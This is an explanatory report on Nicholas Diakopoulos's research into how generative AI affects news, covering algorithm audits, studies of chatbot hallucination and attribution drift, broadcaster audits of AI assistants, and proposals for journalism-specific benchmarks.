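# Nicholas Diakopoulos on generative AI, misinformation and the news

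## Who Diakopoulos is and how he approaches AI and news

Nicholas Diakopoulos is a professor of communication studies at Northwestern University, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. He studies how algorithms and artificial intelligence change the way people make, distribute and read news. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, much of his work has dealt with generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in training data. He examines how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, meaning the people, organisations and systems through which a society produces, distributes and consumes news. He does much of this research with co-authors, some of them students in his lab.

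### From automated earnings reports to chatbots

Diakopoulos came to journalism from computing. His father spent years at *The Providence Journal* in Rhode Island, but Diakopoulos was writing code by age six, according to The Daily Northwestern, the student newspaper. His Northwestern School of Communication profile lists a degree in computer engineering from Brown and a doctorate in computer science from Georgia Tech. In 2017 he founded the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern, where about a dozen students from different fields work with him.

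His book *Automating the News* (2019) describes the field before ChatGPT. Lindén's review of the book quotes its definition of computational journalism as the study of producing information with algorithms "operating within the value system of journalism". The book begins with the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, which in 2014 began using software from the company Automated Insights to write reports on companies' earnings. Journalists wrote the templates and planned the angles, and the software filled in the figures and produced thousands of stories. The arrangement relied on earnings data being clean and regular, and it still produced errors. Diakopoulos (2016), in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, reported that a quick Google search turned up thousands of automated articles that had needed corrections. In some, the software had written that a company missed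 expectations when it had beaten them.

Diakopoulos concluded in the book that human choices shape every stage of such automation, and that algorithms would not replace journalists wholesale. That forecast concerned software that needed a template and a table of data. Large language models (LLMs), the generative models of text behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, need neither. *Incorporation of journalistic approaches into algorithm design* (2025) explains that, until LLMs arrived, the unpredictability of news had kept automated writing out of most of the newsroom. Diakopoulos still held his view in 2023, when he argued in Northwestern's article *AI in the Newsroom* that chatbots write unoriginal text and that someone still has to gather the facts. He said the effect on jobs depends on managers, who could demand ten times as many stories or the same number with ten times as many sources.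 He hopes they will choose the better-sourced stories.

Diakopoulos started the Generative AI in the Newsroom project in 2023 to learn what the tools can do in practice. On its website, practitioners describe what has and has not worked. The Knight Foundation, a large funder of American journalism, gave Northwestern $1 million to expand the project (Northwestern, 2024). Diakopoulos shares the grant with Jeremy Gilbert, who built *The Washington Post*'s automated writing system, Heliograf. They focus the grant on local newsrooms, which have fallen behind larger ones in adopting AI.

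He has also interviewed and surveyed journalists about their use of generative AI. For *Uses of Generative AI in the Newsroom*, Cools and Diakopoulos interviewed early adopters in the Netherlands and Denmark and counted 16 uses, mostly in producing and distributing stories. Diakopoulos, Cools and colleagues (2024) surveyed almost 300 journalists and newsroom staff for the AP report *Generative AI in Journalism*. According to *Algorithms and Authors*, nearly 70% of the newsroom staff in that survey were using generative AI, for tasks ranging from social media posts to article drafts. The interviewees were selected as enthusiasts and the survey respondents chose to reply, so neither study gives a reliable rate of use for newsrooms in general.

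His newsletter, *AI Accountability Review*, covers topics beyond the news. It explains research to policymakers and practitioners. Recent issues listed on Reletter discuss ethics principles, public opinion and the gaps in how companies and outsiders evaluate AI models.

### Testing a system from outside

The newsletter's title comes from "algorithmic accountability," a term Diakopoulos coined in 2013. It means that outsiders test how a system behaves and hold the people behind it answerable for the results. Outsiders have to rely on testing because companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets and fear that disclosure would help people game them, as he wrote in the Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014). In *The Algorithms Beat*, Diakopoulos describes one common method, the audit. An investigator who cannot see the code feeds the system many inputs, records the outputs, and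 uses both to form a theory of how it works. Given a standard for what the outputs should be, the investigator can also count the errors and see whether they fall more heavily on some people than on others. Diakopoulos advises reporters to establish the outcome before investigating the mechanism. In his account, responsibility lies with the people who exercise power through the system, such as its designers, operators and owners.

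He and Jennifer Stark applied the method to Uber in Washington, D.C., sampling waiting times for a car in different neighbourhoods. Waits were longer in census tracts with more people of colour, even after they controlled for income, poverty and population density. They could not attribute the disparity to Uber's algorithm, since drivers also decide where to go. Audits also go out of date. Google, he noted, typically changed its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year, and companies revise their chatbots often enough that a result for one version may not hold for the next.

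In the 2016 essay he proposed making such tests a legal right. Under a "Freedom of Information Processing Act", members of the public could submit a test dataset to a government agency, which would have to run it through its algorithm and return the results. Different outputs for two records that differed only in race would point to discrimination. AI developers now routinely compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and his later case for journalism-specific tests extends the same idea. But a test doesn't force anyone to act on its results. Writing in October 2025 about SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, Diakopoulos credited legal, political and social pressure, together with the media, for holding it to account.

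### Three routes to harm

Generative AI can damage the information ecosystem in three ways. One is that a chatbot can misstate the news without anyone intending it. This is misinformation, meaning false or misleading information, and readers often have no sign that anything is wrong. Early in 2023, Diakopoulos judged 47% of the Bing chatbot's 15 answers about current news to be inaccurate.

People can also use synthetic media to spread disinformation, which is false information spread with intent to deceive. One form is the deepfake, synthetic video, audio or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Forgers can also discredit something real. In July 2026 the office of Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator, released a photograph of him amid rumours that he was dead or comatose. Dan Kennedy reported on his blog Media Nation that an altered version soon appeared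 with an extra finger on the senator's hand, as supposed proof that the genuine photograph was an AI fake. The account that Kennedy named had 1,000 followers. There is good documentation of the fake but not of any effect on what the public believed.

AI answers can also take readers and revenue from the outlets that did the reporting, even when the answers are accurate. Someone who gets the gist of a story from a chatbot or a search summary has less reason to visit the newspaper, which then earns less from advertising and subscriptions. Moore (2026) reports in *AI's biggest threat to journalism isn't job losses, author says* that Rodrigo Zamith, co-author of *Journalism in the Age of AI*, considers the threat to the economics of local news more serious than the replacement of reporters. In April 2026, C.J. Robinson quoted the co-founder of an industry newsletter in the *Columbia Journalism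 Review* (CJR) on a growing feeling that Google is a competitor rather than a partner. Both are opinions from people who know the trade, and neither includes figures for lost visits or income.

This division of the harms is this report's own; Diakopoulos and his co-authors published the work under other headings. It is useful because the harms need different remedies. A more accurate model would make fewer accidental errors, but it would not stop a forger, and it might draw even more readers away from newspapers.

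His group also uses news coverage as evidence of which AI harms occur. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the harms in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries. Of these articles, 50.6% covered societal risks, a category that includes political deception, lost jobs and damage to the news media. The same researchers separated misinformation from malicious use in a study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Depending on the country, between 15.4% and 21.9% of articles dealt with misinformation and between 31.1% and 38.6% with malicious use, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks. These shares measure what editors chose to publish, and some of the articles describe feared harms rather than actual ones. The shares also reflect outlets' politics. In right-leaning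 American outlets, 43.1% of articles on AI harms dealt with malicious use, and some of these were about alleged government efforts to "make AI woke".

### How a language model writes, and what accuracy requires

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, developers run a vast body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

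P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the upright bar means "given".

No term in that product measures whether the sentence is true. After the words "The council voted to close the", both "library" and "school" may be likely, because newspapers have printed many such sentences. The model can finish the sentence fluently whichever building the council closed, even if it closed none. Developers train models further to favour correct answers and admit ignorance, which makes errors rarer but does not eliminate them. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that its sources or the facts do not support. Readers cannot identify a hallucination by its style, because the same process writes the true sentences.

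In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches a collection, such as a newspaper's archive or the live web, for passages relevant to the question. It then adds those passages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes its answer from them. A chatbot built this way can answer questions about events more recent than its training data and can link to the articles behind an answer. But the search may return an old story or the wrong one, and even with the right article the model may write a sentence that the article doesn't support, so readers still have to check the answer against the linked articles.

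For journalists, accuracy involves checking a claim before publishing it, for example against a document or a second source, and telling the reader who made it. A plausible sentence with a link is not enough. Attribution is part of accuracy because readers judge a claim partly by its source. For example, a local paper might print, "The new bridge is unsafe, said Ana Ruiz, whose firm lost the contract to build it." If Ruiz said this, the sentence accurately reports her words, and the lost contract gives readers a reason to doubt her. If the sentence is shortened to "The new bridge is unsafe," it becomes a claim about engineering that nobody has checked. Turning a named person's opinion into a statement of fact in this way is called attribution drift.

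In the 2023 article, Diakopoulos said that the need for human review varies with the task. He allowed that a 1% error rate might be a low risk where a mistake would do very little harm, though he was not suggesting that journalists lower their standards. Review is also harder than it sounds, because an editor who compared the shortened bridge sentence with the original article would find the same bridge, the same adjective and a working link, and could still miss an error.

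## How chatbots misstate the news

Diakopoulos began testing chatbots on the news in February 2023, just after Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing. He asked it news questions and fact-checked the answers. Seven of the 15 answers were faulty, an error rate of 47%. In one of them, as Willison (2023) noted, the chatbot dated a train derailment in Ohio to 9 February, six days after it happened.

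Diakopoulos also checked the references. Several responses cited a page that contained no evidence for the sentence it was supposed to support. Some of these sentences were true and others false. In a passage that Roblog's *Can We Trust Search Engines with Generative AI?* (2023) reproduces, he wrote that the links convey "a sort of unwarranted credibility" either way, because readers take the name of a news outlet as a reason to trust the claim.

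The 47% is now only of historical interest. It is based on fifteen questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 70%, and Microsoft replaced that version of the chatbot long ago. But other researchers soon found the same problem with references. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford checked Bing's chatbot and three competitors by hand in February and March 2023. According to Axios' *Chat-based search flunks the "show your work" test* (2023), they concluded that the tools had a "facade of trustworthiness" but didn't adequately document their answers. Liu told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the most fluent statements were the least likely to draw on the cited pages. Two years later the Tow Center at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. Fortune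 (2025) reported that the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong and rarely expressed uncertainty.

### Three tools and 300 documents about TikTok

Those tools all had to find the right page on the open web before writing about it. A reporter on a long investigation often already has the documents and wants help reading them. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested what still goes wrong in that case. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers.

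The researchers wrote five queries, from broad to specific. In the first, they asked for the dominant arguments for a ban. In the second, they asked for a summary of the discussion in the five most comprehensive documents, and in the third, for the arguments about a national threat in executive orders. In the fourth, they asked for a comparison of the Supreme Court's ruling in *TikTok v. Garland* and a *Washington Post* article about the case, naming both documents. In the fifth, they asked for the arguments in the ruling point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers. They ran the queries with 10, 100 and 300 documents. They drew the smaller sets at random but included the ruling and the *Post* article in every set.

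The three tools handle documents differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro took in the whole collection, about 923,000 tokens, in its input. NotebookLM, also from Google, is a RAG system that adds citations to its answers. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, also retrieves passages, but the feature the researchers used accepts at most 100 files, so ChatGPT produced only 10 responses, while the other two tools produced 15 each.

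One author read all 40 responses sentence by sentence and graded each hallucination as mild (a doubtful detail added to correct information), moderate (false but plausible) or alarming (badly distorted or made up). Twelve responses, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination.

| Tool | Responses | Responses with a hallucination | Average number in a faulty response | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
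| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 | 24 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 | 6 |

The table corrects a slip in the paper, whose results text gives 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT. According to the methods section, ChatGPT was the tool with 10 responses. The severity grades also support the correction. Hagar and colleagues report 5 alarming hallucinations, or 14% of the total, which fits the 36 in the table. The denominators as printed would give a total of 31, and 5 of 31 is 16%. The rate is 40% for both tools either way.

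Half of the hallucinations were moderate and 13 were mild. In one of the alarming cases, ChatGPT presented the ban as American lawmakers' response to a Chinese policy, a claim that does not appear in the document it cited.

### Unsupported descriptions and attribution drift

Most of the errors did not fit the categories that the researchers had borrowed from earlier work, such as wrong numbers and wrong dates, so the researchers described two new kinds. In the first, a tool characterises a source in a way that nothing in the source supports. It might add that an article was "written for a general audience", or that a court filing was "intended for legal practitioners". A reporter may use these seemingly harmless remarks to decide how much weight a document deserves.

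The second kind of error is attribution drift, as in the example of the unsafe bridge. A senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. The worries of someone quoted in a newspaper were stated as fact, without attribution. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" but did not identify who held the view. All three tools made both kinds of error.

Hagar and colleagues trace the errors to differences in how journalists and models treat evidence. For a journalist, a claim's reliability depends on who made it, so the name has to stay attached. A model processes a ruling, a speech and a news article as one body of text, and its sentences sound equally authoritative whatever the evidence behind them. The researchers conclude that better models will not be enough, and they want newsroom tools that keep the speaker's name attached at every step and reject any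 output without a traceable source.

That explanation fits the errors, but the researchers did not test it. They looked only at finished answers, and four of their five queries did not ask for the source of each claim. An editor would probably try adding that request first. Until someone compares answers with and without it, nobody can say how much of the drift comes from the way models work rather than the way people question them.

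The title also overstates the results. The researchers write that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations", and they advise journalists that names and figures are probably accurate. Yet they report that several of the hallucinations contained fabricated quotations, which any newsroom would consider serious factual errors.

### How far 40 responses can go

The paper's practical advice is that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt, and that newsrooms should prefer tools like NotebookLM that cite their sources. It rests mainly on the gap between 13% and 40%. NotebookLM and Gemini each gave 15 responses, of which 2 and 6 were faulty. Suppose the two tools were in fact equally reliable, so that the 8 faulty responses fell among the 30 at random. The probability that NotebookLM would get k of them is

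P(k) = C(15, k) × C(15, 8 − k) / C(30, 8)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 0, 1 and 2 the probabilities add up to 0.107. A split at least as uneven in Gemini's favour is equally likely, which brings the total to about 0.21. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and its result means that two equally good tools would show a gap this wide about one time in five. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they rule out chance. Pooling ChatGPT with Gemini (10 faulty responses out of 25) only lowers it to about 0.15.

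NotebookLM may still be the better tool. With 15 responses each, the test would usually miss a real difference of this size, and the researchers would have needed roughly three times as many for a good chance of detecting it. But their results also suggest that the query matters. ChatGPT and Gemini both hallucinated at every collection size when asked to compare the two named documents, and that query produced 5 of their 10 faulty responses.

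The study also used only one annotator. Whether a sentence overinterprets its source is a matter of judgement, and there is no way to know how often a second reader would have agreed. The documents covered a single legal dispute. Hagar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample cannot establish precise error rates and ask readers to treat the findings as "directional". On that reading, the study is good evidence that attribution drift happens in current newsroom tools, though only weak evidence of how often it happens.

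### What the larger audits count

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied a much larger sample of answers for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, meaning adding value judgements that the cited source had not made. They found a significant problem on at least one criterion in 45% of them.

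Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three chatbots. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. The four were nearly level on accuracy. Many of the factual errors came from outdated information rather than invention. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death.

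The journalists also rated whether answers separated opinion from fact, which is the closest thing to a large-sample measure of attribution drift. They found significant failures in 6% of answers. Copilot, for example, told Czech Radio as fact that NATO membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history", when its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. The share ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another, perhaps partly because some journalists marked more strictly than others.

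One reason to be careful with the 45% is that the evaluators worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, and the EBU published the results with a call for AI companies and regulators to act. Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led Gemini to name broadcasters without linking to them. The answers were also more than a year old by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the figure. The same article reports that 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news.

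Newer models did far better in a test with a different design. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a model write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC News stories in six languages over 14 days in February 2026. They put the questions to six chatbots with web search turned on. Four answered more than 90% correctly, with Gemini 3 Flash (95.6%) just ahead of Grok 4 (95.0%). GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

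Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models understand Hindi well enough, but their searches often led them to English pages with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said Indian sailors made up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers. English-language sources gave 10% to 12%, and a chatbot that found one of them answered 10%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) puts the error rate, excluding GPT-4o mini, at about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% in the other languages. The researchers sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have widened the gap.

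Accuracy also dropped sharply when a question contained a false premise. The BBC had reported that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025. The researchers changed the question to credit the figure to the Heritage Foundation. A chatbot that only matched the number to the topic would choose 53% and confirm the wrong source. On questions like this, the accuracy of four models fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false premise 64% of the time. Each model answered 100 English questions written to mislead, so the scores show a weakness but not how often ordinary users run into it.

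Chatbots do better with well-known falsehoods. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, using false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. One likely reason chatbots handle these falsehoods better is that fact-checkers have already written about widespread propaganda, but not about details that individual users misremember.

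### Why the percentages disagree

The 45% from 2025 and the 90% from 2026 don't show a change over time, because the two teams counted different things. In the bridge example, suppose a chatbot writes "The new bridge is unsafe" and leaves out Ana Ruiz and her lost contract. Hagar and colleagues would count this as a hallucination. A journalist in the EBU study would probably mark the answer down for presenting opinion as fact, and might mark it down again if it had no link. In a multiple-choice test that asked what the newspaper had reported about the bridge, the chatbot would pick "unsafe" and score full marks. Suzgun and colleagues scored the chosen option regardless of the chatbot's source, so attribution drift in the accompanying text would not have lowered the score.

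Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. A multiple-choice question tests one fact, while a written answer may contain twenty. If each of twenty statements has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of such answers would contain an error. This may help explain why the company Forum AI, in *Introducing NewsBench*, found at least one factual error in about 30% of chatbot responses. ChatGPT did better than Grok in that test, with errors in about 9% of responses compared with 43%, whereas Grok 4 had beaten GPT-5 by ten points on the BBC questions in the multiple-choice audit. Newsrooms that follow the advice to choose the right tool will therefore get different answers depending on the test they consult.

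### Which findings outlast the models

The 2023 error rate is more out of date than the 2023 complaint about references. In 2025 the broadcasters' journalists were still finding links to pages that did not contain the claim, which one journalist at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called "ceremonial citations". Suzgun and colleagues found no significant correlation among the six chatbots in the 2026 audit between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 cited a page in nearly every response but ranked fifth for accuracy.

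The evidence on attribution drift is more mixed. BBC journalists had run a similar test in December 2024. Between that round and the next, six months later, the share of answers they rated as having significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. This is only a rough trend, because the samples were small (362 and 237 answers) and the methods differed slightly. Still, the improvement came in ordinary consumer products, which is some evidence against the view that the problem will persist until companies redesign their tools around attribution. The problem had not disappeared by 2026, when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the models were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

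The advice to worry less about facts than about interpretation holds only for people who supply their own documents, and the 2026 audit supports it in that case. Misreading a correct source caused 3% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, while more than 70% arose because the chatbot had found the wrong source or nothing useful. A reporter who has uploaded court filings should therefore concentrate on checking who said what. Someone who asks a chatbot about today's news first needs to check that it found the right story and that the names, dates and figures match.

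## Testing AI against journalistic standards

A newsroom choosing between AI tools needs a test that counts the mistakes journalists care about. Most benchmarks were built by AI researchers and companies for other purposes. In *Leveraging Professional Ethics for Responsible AI*, Diakopoulos, Trattner and colleagues (2024) proposed using journalism's own standards instead. Developers can use principles journalists already have, such as truth, independence and accountability, to design AI for news and to judge the result.

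They had in mind value-sensitive design and ethics-based audits. In value-sensitive design, designers work out which values matter to the people a system affects and let those values guide their technical choices from the start. In an ethics-based audit, an auditor checks the system's behavior against stated principles. To protect independence, for example, the designers of a tool that ranks story ideas could keep data about advertisers out of it. An auditor could later enter ideas critical of a large advertiser to see whether the tool ranks them lower.

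### Judging the output, the interaction and the ethics

In *Domain-Specific Evaluation Strategies for AI in Journalism*, Nishal, Li and Diakopoulos (2024) proposed a framework for newsrooms to judge an AI tool by the quality of its output, how well people can work with it, and its fit with professional ethics.

Their example for output is a news summary. General tests measure whether the text is clear, fluent and coherent, but an editor also wants to know whether it is newsworthy. A coherent summary of a council meeting can still open with a routine item, such as the approval of last month's minutes.

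To test interaction, Nishal and colleagues suggest measuring how much a reporter's draft changes in meaning after a tool comments on it, as a sign that the tool contributed a new angle. The measure is crude, since a draft can also change for the worse. But there is a good reason to test interaction separately, because in earlier research they cite, models that ranked lower on benchmarks still did well when people worked with them.

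The interaction also affects how many errors are tolerable, so the same error rate could be acceptable for brainstorming but not for publication. A reporter who asks for twenty story ideas expects to discard most of them and will check the facts behind any worth pursuing, so a small error wastes a few minutes. Readers see only the finished text, and nobody will check it again before they rely on it.

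For ethics, a newsroom can test a tool against its own code or style guide. If the code requires reporters to seek a reply from anyone they accuse, an editor could check whether a drafted story leaves room for one. But the codes have faults. In 2016 Steve Bien-Aimé argued that the AP's stylebook normalises sport as a male space, and a model that followed it perfectly would do the same. Nishal and colleagues see the exercise as a chance for journalists to re-examine their codes. They also warn that fine-tuned versions of one model can differ drastically in how well their output reflects a value, so newsrooms would have to repeat the tests. They wrote a position paper and did not try the measures out.

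### Two kinds of validity

Li, Hagar and colleagues, including Diakopoulos, then designed a test with journalists in *Towards Ecologically Valid LLM Benchmarks* (2025). They began with two common criticisms of existing benchmarks, that they don't test what their makers claim they test (construct validity) and that they don't represent how people actually use the models (ecological validity).

A multiple-choice exam in media law could lack construct validity if its makers present the score as a measure of editorial judgement, because the questions mostly test recall. It could also lack ecological validity, because editors don't work by choosing between four answers. Exams are still a popular source of benchmarks. The best known of these benchmarks, MMLU, has questions from 57 subjects.

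CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI had promoted for its improved visual reasoning, had mixed results on tasks that matter to newsrooms. When researchers at the Tow Center asked it when and where photographs were taken, and by whom, it did slightly better than before. But when Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, tested it on geolocation (working out where a photograph was taken), it did significantly worse than an earlier OpenAI model. Both tasks involve visual reasoning, so neither group could have learned what it needed to know from a single score for that skill.

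The scoring rule matters too. CJR describes research at OpenAI that blames hallucination partly on tests that reward guessing. On a question with four options, a model that guesses blindly earns a quarter of a point on average, while a model that declines to answer earns nothing. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would remove the advantage:

(1/4 × 1) − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0

Newsrooms would usually rather have no answer than a wrong one, so they might want a larger penalty.

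### The workshop and its four design problems

Li and colleagues based their design on a day-long workshop with 23 journalism practitioners from American news organisations and universities. Three of the researchers later discussed it in Hacks/Hackers' *AI Real Talk Series* for journalists and technologists. According to the announcement, the workshop took place in May 2025. Participants worked in groups of three or four, and each group worked on one newsroom use or one value. The researchers had chosen six uses and six values, drawing on earlier studies and a survey of the participants.

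| Newsroom use | Example |
|---|---|
| Information extraction | Pulling names out of documents |
| Semantic search | Searching transcripts for a concept |
| Summarisation | Writing bullet points for the top of an article |
| Content transformation | Turning a story into a quiz |
| Background research | Finding relevant documents in an archive |
| Fact-checking | Verifying claims in a politician's speech |

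The values were accuracy, transparency, confidence or uncertainty, accountability, objectivity or bias, and timeliness. Every participant had some experience using or building AI for news, and the researchers analysed session notes rather than recordings. The findings are therefore a good guide to the problems interested practitioners run into, but not to what journalists in general think.

One problem was that participants struggled to turn the details they cared about in their own tasks into a test for journalism as a whole. A summary that a reporter will use as research must meet different criteria from one that goes straight to readers, and a summary of a narrative feature needs tension that would be out of place in a factual report. Li and colleagues concluded that every test should state its context, including the intended audience and the type of document.

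Participants also had trouble turning values into metrics. They readily named accuracy as a criterion, but its meaning changed with the task. For search, they proposed measuring precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the tool returns. If an archive holds 20 relevant documents, a tool that returns 10 documents, 9 of them relevant, has a precision of 90% and a recall of 45%. A tool that returns 40 documents, 18 of them relevant, has a precision of 45% and a recall of 90%. An editor on deadline would prefer the shorter list, while an investigative reporter who needs to find every relevant document would prefer the longer one.

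The same choices arise when a newsroom scores a summary. As an illustration, suppose a tool summarises an article about a library closure in four claims:

1. The council voted 5–4 to close the library, according to the minutes.
2. The library had 30,000 visits last year, according to its annual report.
3. The closure will save $200,000 a year.
4. Two of the six staff will move to other branches, the union said.

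All four claims are correct, but the article attributed the savings figure to the mayor and the summary didn't. The summary scores 4 out of 4 on facts and 3 out of 4 on attribution. The average is 87.5%, the same as for a summary that named every source but got one figure wrong, so a newsroom that wants to catch attribution drift has to report the scores separately. It also has to decide which claims need a source. An editor who thinks a public vote doesn't need a source would drop the first claim from the count and score the summary 2 out of 3 on attribution.

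Data ownership was another difficulty. A test needs an answer key, and newsrooms can rarely spare the skilled people needed to build one. Some participants favoured testing on published stories. Others wanted private data, because a model may already have been trained on published articles, but keeping the data private makes the test less transparent. When the researchers later asked participants for internal data, they responded positively to sharing it for research, but no organisation agreed to release it for a public benchmark.

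The remaining problem was adaptability, because newsrooms differ in their business aims and in what they count as bias, and journalists differ in how well they write prompts. One group wanted to test a search tool with both novice and expert prompts, since a tool that works for a data journalist may not work for a colleague who enters only a few words.

### A cookbook for evaluations

Li and colleagues responded with a prototype "cookbook" of three computational notebooks, which are documents that combine explanations with code the user can run. Newsrooms can copy and edit the notebooks. All three are for information extraction and use data that journalists had checked and published with their stories. One draws on The Markup's investigation of banned goods on Amazon, and another on a *Washington Post* investigation of unwanted sexual behaviour on six apps.

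The third uses a story by MuckRock, a news site that specialises in public records, about whether federal agencies use AI to handle Freedom of Information Act requests. Volunteers had read the agencies' official reports from 2023 and 2024 and noted what each agency wrote about its use of AI. The notebook prompts a model to do the same job in five parts.

The evaluation overview explains the story, the data and the test in plain language, so a journalist can decide whether the evaluation is relevant. The data section describes each field, includes code for downloading the reports and points out gaps and possible human errors in the answer key. The task details section gives the prompt for extracting the year, the agency, whether the agency used machine learning or AI, and the passage describing that use. It also estimates the cost and records the context: text from unstructured PDF files,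 for internal use. The prompt and the list of models are in separate blocks, so users can change them without breaking the rest of the code.

The metrics part explains how to turn a value into a score, in this case by comparing the model's answers with the volunteers'. In one of the three datasets, people had marked some entries "unsure", and the researchers used those entries to test how models handled uncertainty. The last part, model performance, contains the code that calculates the scores and shows the models side by side. Li and colleagues present the cookbook as a method and don't use it to recommend a model.

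A high score in the MuckRock notebook would still leave work for a reporter, because the answer key records what agencies wrote about themselves. A model that answers "yes" may have read the report correctly, but a journalist who then writes that the agency uses AI would need to attribute that claim to the agency.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the prototype's limits. They found few public datasets that included both reporters' annotations and an account of the method. Newsrooms usually release such data only after publication, when the reporter no longer needs to know which tool to use. The researchers had to infer realistic prompts from published descriptions of the reporting, and they had no way to show how values trade off against each other. To get feedback, they presented one notebook in a webinar, where attendees discussed it in 11 small groups. This is a reasonable way to improve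 a prototype but weak evidence that a newsroom would run one on deadline.

### A shared benchmark or a cookbook

The workshop participants disagreed about whether journalism needed a common benchmark. Supporters thought it would give the industry leverage over developers and help newsrooms decide whether to adopt a new model. They wanted news organisations to invest together in a standard dataset. Developers already compete on benchmark leaderboards, so a respected news benchmark might push them to work on attribution.

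Competition can also make a benchmark less reliable. CJR cites a study that found large companies privately tested many variants of their models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, and released only the best scores. A benchmark's public questions and answers can also end up in training data, and a model may then score well by reproducing those answers.

Many participants preferred a cookbook, which would let each newsroom test models on its own tasks and by its own standards. A newsroom that uses unpublished documents also runs less risk of testing a model on its training data. The three prototype notebooks use public data, some of it from stories published in 2019 and 2020, so they lack this protection unless a newsroom substitutes its own unpublished documents.

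Local tests can also be too small to give precise results. Suppose a small newsroom tests a model on 50 documents and it gets 45 right, or 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or about 4 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 8 points either way. The newsroom couldn't reliably tell this model from one that is right 85% of the time. With 1,000 documents the margin would be about 2 points, but few local papers could prepare an answer key of that size.

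Li and colleagues hope that newsrooms will create many notebooks and that someone can eventually combine them into a benchmark for the whole field. That will be hard, because every change that adapts a notebook to one newsroom makes its scores less comparable with those of other newsrooms. A shared set of tasks that no newsroom edits would help. CJR recommends that the industry share the expense of rigorous testing and that each newsroom design "fail tests" for the tasks it cares about most.

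### NewsBench and its AI judges

In 2026 the company Forum AI launched NewsBench, which is much closer to the shared benchmark. (It is unrelated to the NewsBench of Miao Li, Ming-Bin Chen and colleagues (2024), which tests editorial skills in Chinese journalism.) Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and scored 12,542 responses for accuracy, neutrality and the quality of their sources. To score them, it had former officials, economists, journalists and other experts from both American parties define a good answer, then adjusted AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

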